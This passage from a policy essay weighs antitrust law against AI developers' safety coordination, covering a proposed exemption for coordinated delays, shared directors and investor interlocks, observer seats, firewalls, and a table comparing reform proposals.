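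Some members of Congress have been more sympathetic. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026. The bill would protect companies that share information about certain serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. It would also protect coordinated delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. In court, the companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The department could still ask a judge to stop them.

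Just Security's article supports the bill and comes from people who had developed a similar proposal. The bill's conditions are fairly strict, but it would be difficult to prove that a company had only one purpose when a delay also saves it money. Notifying the Justice Department would help by creating a record before anyone knew how profitable the delay would be.

### Does antitrust law block useful cooperation?

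Just Security gives an example of cooperation that antitrust fears have held back. Chinese companies have trained models on answers from American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Each American developer sees only part of this activity, so the developers could detect more by comparing suspicious accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify the copying, and they had not discussed how to counter it.

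This is good evidence that company lawyers are nervous, but weaker evidence that the law forbids the cooperation, since sharing a list of suspicious accounts doesn't limit anyone's output. Employees may also find antitrust law a convenient excuse for not helping a rival. The lawyers' caution still makes sense, because if a jury decided that an agreement had cost customers $150 million, the developers would owe triple that, or $450 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of them.

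Agency guidance would only partly solve this problem, because it doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who sued in September 2026. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but many companies remained uncertain until Congress passed a specific protection the next year.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, but doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed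 an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Both sides are probably right about different kinds of cooperation. Developers have a good case for clearer rules on sharing warnings, attack data and test methods, because this sharing leaves them free to compete. The critics' case is much stronger against a general permission for developers to decide together how fast AI should improve. Companies can already ask the agencies about a specific plan in advance, but according to Just Security the answer often takes months. That is too slow for an urgent warning, but not for a slowdown that developers have been discussing since the summer.

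### Do private ties add anything?

A shared director could tell each board whether the other developer had stopped training. This would solve the trust problem in the example, but it is also how a shared leader helps a cartel catch cheaters. An outside evaluator with access to both developers could do the same job without owning shares in either or voting on their plans. The evaluator would learn secrets from both, so the developers would still need rules about what it could pass on. But they could publish those rules and show them to the government, whereas conversations between directors are private.

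Confidentiality is a better argument for private ties. Some safety information is too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's members can already share information privately, but SpaceXAI and the smaller startups don't belong to it. An investor with stakes in several of those startups could quickly warn them of a flaw, probably legally. The developer that found the flaw could also contact the startups directly.

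Developers don't seem to need shared directors to start talking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already working together before the lawsuit, and no director connects OpenAI to either of the others. The developers' shared investors don't all want a slowdown. Nvidia profits from its customers' rivalry, and Parekh reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed with the idea of a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay.

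The biggest difference between public pledges and private agreements is how soon outsiders can object. Customers challenged the public pledges six days after Amodei's essay, but the Justice Department didn't challenge Apple and Google's private 2005 no-poach agreement until 2010.

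## Which rules would reduce the harms, and at what cost?

Disclosure rules would probably do the most good for the burden they impose, because the government often doesn't know that two private companies are linked. Wider bans would do more to prevent collusion and leaks among young AI developers, but very little at OpenAI and Anthropic, where outside investors don't have the votes to choose directors. Bans also push investors toward other kinds of link. An investor barred from a second board seat may ask for an observer's seat or, if that is barred too, a contractual right to the board's papers.

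### Telling the government in advance

Miles and colleagues propose that a company notify the FTC or the Justice Department before appointing anyone who might create an interlock. The appointment could not take effect until a waiting period ended or the government approved it. They might limit the rule to cases where one company is large or both are in highly innovative industries, which would still cover most AI developers.

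Nili (2023), in *The Peculiar Case of Horizontal Directors*, suggests a milder rule: a company could apply to the FTC for a waiver before appointing a shared director, and the FTC could refuse. The Federal Reserve already grants waivers to people who want to serve at more than one banking company, if it decides competition won't suffer substantially.

Under Nili's plan, companies would apply only if they wanted legal certainty, so one with something to hide presumably wouldn't. Miles and colleagues would make notification compulsory but let the government approve useful interlocks. They think approval is most justified in industries that are short of expertise and have too many competitors for collusion to be likely. The leading AI developers might be short of expertise but too few to make collusion unlikely.

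A notice filed only when a director joins would miss companies that become competitors later. It probably wouldn't have caught Andreessen Horowitz's seats at Databricks and Fivetran, since the two companies weren't rivals when the firm first invested. Companies would have to update their notices, perhaps once a year.

A dispute over the FTC's merger form gives some idea of what disclosure costs. The form that took effect in 2025 added about 20 categories of information, including certain overlapping officers and directors, according to Mondaq's *New HSR Rule Struck Down and Vacated*. The FTC estimated that the average form would take 105 hours to complete instead of 37, at a total cost of about $139.3 million a year (Thompson Hine's *Antitrust MonTHly February 2026* (2026)). In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, partly because of these costs. The FTC appealed, and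 the appeals court temporarily put the ruling on hold (WilmerHale, 2026). In May, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, asked for cuts to several requirements, especially for mergers between companies that don't compete.

A notice about one director would be much shorter. If each of the 6,409 interlocks that Miles and colleagues counted had required ten hours of work at $500 an hour, the notices would have cost about $32 million in total, spread over the years in which those directors joined. Cautious lawyers would add to the cost by filing notices for many harmless appointments.

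The delay could hurt an AI developer more than the paperwork. OpenAI needed new directors within days when Sam Altman returned in November 2023, and a month's wait could have prolonged the crisis. Officials would also gain a say in who governs AI developers, and they may have favorites. Ferguson openly sympathized with Musk when the FTC commented on Musk's lawsuit. Requiring officials to decide quickly and publish their reasons would reduce this risk.

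### Banning investor-level interlocks

Someone who challenges an investment firm for having partners on the boards of two rival companies may have to prove that the firm controlled how those partners acted. Miles and colleagues want courts to move toward treating these interlocks as per se illegal, partly to avoid messy lawsuits over control. Their argument is strongest where the firm has invested in at least one of the two companies. This is true of 3,600 of the 4,632 investor-level interlocks they found, so banning those would roughly triple the number of illegal links in their data.

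A ban on investor-level interlocks would deal with leaks inside the investment firm and with partners who go easy on a rival, without anyone having to prove either. It would also close an obvious loophole in the existing law. Miles and colleagues expect these interlocks to become more common because investment firms are growing and companies that fear enforcement can use two people instead of one.

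Among AI companies, the ban would mostly affect startups that still give board seats to investors. A venture capital firm with a partner on one developer's board could invest in a competitor but couldn't put another partner on the competitor's board. The competitor would go without a director who knew the industry and had a large financial interest in the company's success.

The ban would miss many investors in AI. Law professor Jennifer Fan explains in LMU Loyola Law School's *Governing the Wild West of AI* that the lead investor in each funding round used to ask for a board seat. She argues that this pattern has broken down as hedge funds, mutual funds and the investment arms of technology giants have begun to fund startups.

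### Companies with no sales, or only staff in common

Lemley and Wansley would extend Section 8 to companies that have no revenue in a market but have indicated they intend to enter it. Miles and colleagues support a similar change. Such a change would probably have covered Reid Hoffman's positions at OpenAI and Inflection AI in 2022.

Miles and colleagues had good board data for 1,222 companies without revenue. About 280 of them had a board or investor-level interlock that the exemption for small sales currently protects. The new rule would reach many of these interlocks while a director can still steer a startup away from a rival's business. A director might also steer the startup into selling itself to the rival. Partly for this reason, Lemley and Wansley would make it presumptively illegal for a monopolist to buy a startup that might compete with it.

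The main difficulty is deciding what a startup intends, because AI startups often describe their ambitions very broadly and many change their plans within a year. A law that relied on their statements could cover almost any pair of AI companies. Requiring a detailed business plan as proof of intent would encourage founders not to write one. Congress could limit the rule to startups that have raised a lot of money, since those are more likely to become serious competitors.

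Section 8 may be poorly suited to collusion over hiring, according to Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues. They say their results support closer scrutiny of shared leaders, but they don't propose a ban. Machiraju and colleagues argued in CPI Antitrust Chronicle that Section 8's sales exemptions exclude hiring altogether, so Congress would probably have to change the law to cover companies that compete only for employees.

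To apply a new law, officials would need a way to tell which companies compete for staff. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues measured this with LinkedIn profiles. For each pair of firms, they compared the other companies where employees had worked before or went afterwards. They left out moves between the two firms because a no-poach agreement would have reduced those. By this measure, Apple's closest competitors for staff were Intuit and the biotechnology company Genentech, and Apple had no-poach agreements with both. Officials could use a similar calculation to check whether a drug-discovery company and a chatbot developer hire from the same pool of researchers.

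Even so, a rule based on this measure would miss some of the agreements. Apple's agreement with J. Crew, for instance, had little to do with competition for engineers. This overlap would have to increase by more than 12 standard deviations to match the effect of gaining a shared leader, and no real pair of companies is likely to change that much.

Banning all shared leaders would catch such cases but burden many more companies. Between 2000 and 2009, 38 percent of listed American companies shared a leader with another listed company, but only 8 percent shared one with a company in the same broad industry. Requiring AI developers to report shared leaders, and investigating any sudden drop in hiring between the linked companies, would make more sense.

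### Observers, information rights and firewalls

Lemley and Wansley would also apply Section 8 to board observers, and to any manager of one company who is a director or officer of a competitor. They doubt Alphabet would send its chief executive to a startup's board, but it might send a vice president who doesn't legally count as an officer. The U.S. Department of Justice has already argued that an observer can sometimes count as a director, and a clear statute would save courts from deciding when.

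Limiting observers has drawbacks because, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, observer seats help companies form partnerships and let foreign investors follow a business without controlling it, which can ease national security reviews. The benefit for foreign investment is probably smaller for AI developers, because the US government can review foreign investments that come with an observer seat at a company with sensitive technology, even when the investor gains no control.

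Banning board observers might do little to stop information from reaching investors. Microsoft, for example, expected to keep receiving information from OpenAI without an observer seat. A rule could therefore require developers to publish which investors and partners are entitled to see their finances, unreleased models, training methods or model weights. Nili wants companies to disclose more about their directors' other posts, because it is often hard to find out even which industries the other companies they direct are in.

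Reporting these contracts would fill a gap in merger review. *Control Capture and Competition* (2026) points out that a company can escape that review if it gains control of another by contract, without buying shares. Publicly traded companies already disclose their most important contracts, though they can black out parts. A private developer such as OpenAI generally doesn't have to disclose them. A list of who may see which information would take little work to prepare. It should leave out the figures, because publishing a developer's sales forecasts or planned prices would help rivals coordinate.

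A firewall would go further by restricting how an investor uses the information. The FTC required one in 2010, when it let PepsiCo buy bottlers that also handled a competitor's drinks, on condition that PepsiCo restrict its employees' access to the competitor's confidential information. A similar rule could apply to any investor with confidential information from two AI developers. Microsoft, for example, would have to keep what it learns from OpenAI away from the employees who manage its investment in Anthropic. Keeping it from the people who train Microsoft's own models would be a much bigger loss for Microsoft, which paid for the right to use OpenAI's research.

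Firewalls don't remove the financial reason to compete less aggressively with a rival. The price cut in the earlier example gained a fund $3 million on one developer and lost it $7 million on the other. If the fund pays each partner 1 percent of its total profits, the partner on the first developer's board loses $40,000, even if that partner never sees the other developer's papers. If the fund instead paid partners 1 percent of only the profits from companies on whose boards they sit, the same partner would gain $30,000. A firewall rule would therefore work better if it also covered partners' pay.

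### Using shared directors as evidence of collusion

Miles and colleagues' last proposal needs no new legislation. People who sue over collusion rarely have a recording of the agreement, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as prices that stay high while costs fall. They can also show that the companies had an opportunity to agree, such as a trade association meeting. Miles and colleagues argue that a shared director, or an investor with people on both boards, should count as such an opportunity. Because the penalties for collusion are much heavier than losing a director, they think even one successful case could deter other companies from forming these links.

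Evidence of a shared director should be able to decide a close case, but it should not be enough to prove collusion when the other evidence is weak. The cartel convictions that Gopalan and colleagues studied suggest that sharing a director roughly triples the odds that two rivals are colluding. If a jury puts the chance of collusion at 10 percent based on the other evidence, tripling the odds raises it to 25 percent, well short of the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the jury starts at 40 percent, the shared director raises the chance to 67 percent, which meets that standard.

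This proposal could discourage people from spreading safety practices. If a director persuaded two developers to delay dangerous models, a plaintiff could argue that the delays were parallel conduct and that the director gave the developers an opportunity to arrange them. The proposal would do little to help the consumers who sued over the slowdown in September 2026, since no known director connects OpenAI to Anthropic or Google.

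### The case against wider bans

Some critics object to stretching the existing law. Section 8 may be meant to prevent harm before it happens, but that purpose "is not a statutory blank check" (Antitrust Magazine Online, 2023). This is a good reason for Congress, rather than the agencies, to decide whether to extend the ban.

A more practical objection is that too few people are qualified to be directors. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues note that qualified leaders are scarce, and that requiring some directors to be independent of the company narrows the choice further. Industry expertise seems to help. Miles and colleagues cite a study of private Italian high-tech companies in which those with more expertise on their boards invested more in innovation, but only up to a point.

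The leading AI developers don't seem to need directors from their rivals, though. Anthropic's trust chose a co-founder of Netflix and the head of a drug company, and OpenAI added two bankers. A developer that wants a director who understands AI can choose a researcher, or someone who has left a competitor's board.

Nili would limit the ban's drawbacks by exempting industries with many competitors. Regulators measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would score 3,000, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the government's 2023 merger guidelines. The ban would still cover developers like these, but it might not cover the many companies that build products on their models. Miles and colleagues reply that the law should stop markets from becoming concentrated,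 because antitrust can do little afterwards.

Shared directors may also make research more efficient. Poberejsky (2023) estimates that sharing a director with a rival increases the quantity of innovation by 17 percent and its quality by 30 percent, because the two companies duplicate less work. Miles and colleagues say no study has found better product innovation. Both could be right, since Poberejsky's estimates are based on patents, and two companies can produce more patents while giving customers fewer competing products. In AI, some duplication is also useful for safety, because a second team may discover a danger the first missed.

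Eldar and Grennan found that startups did better when the law made it safer for their directors to serve several companies, and supporters of venture capital can cite this against a ban on interlocks. But a ban limited to direct competitors would still let investors advise all their other startups. An investor with two competing startups could also keep both investments and give up one board seat.

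The existing law already gives many directors a year to leave after their companies start competing. Congress could give investors with interlocks the same period, which may seem fairer than punishing them immediately. A longer period would be easier on investors but hard to justify in AI, because a director can learn about several new models in a year.

The safety argument is harder to answer with a general rule. A director who understands dangerous models might help two boards, though there is little sign so far that shared directors have done much for AI safety. The government could grant a waiver on condition that the director didn't see either company's prices, hiring plans or release dates. That condition would be awkward, because safety decisions often affect when a model comes out. An outside adviser could give both developers the same safety advice without joining either board, and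 the developers could publish most of it.

The table shows how each proposal would affect safety norms, collusion and leaks. The last column marks rules that would help with one but make another worse.

| Rule | Collusion | Leaks | Spread of safety practices | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory advance notice | Helps, if officials act on it | Helps, if officials act on it | Little effect | No |
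| Waivers granted in advance | Worsens, if officials approve links that are now illegal | Worsens, for the same reason | Helps, if the waiver is for a safety expert | **Yes** |
| Ban on investor-level interlocks | Helps | Helps | Worsens slightly, by removing a private channel | **Yes** |
| Ban covers companies with no sales | Helps protect future competition | Helps | Worsens slightly, if startups lose experienced directors | **Yes** |
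| Ban covers companies that compete only for staff | Helps with no-poach agreements | Helps a little | Worsens slightly, if safety experts have to leave a board | **Yes** |
| Limits on observers | Helps | Helps, unless contracts provide the same papers | Worsens, if safety experts can't observe two boards | **Yes** |
| Public reporting of information rights | Helps a little, but worsens if companies publish the figures too | Helps people notice risky access | Little effect | Only if companies publish figures |
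| Mandatory firewalls | Helps a little, but the financial incentive remains | Helps | Worsens, unless safety warnings can pass through | **Yes** |
| Links as evidence of collusion | Helps | Little direct effect | Worsens, if directors fear that safety advice will look like collusion | **Yes** |
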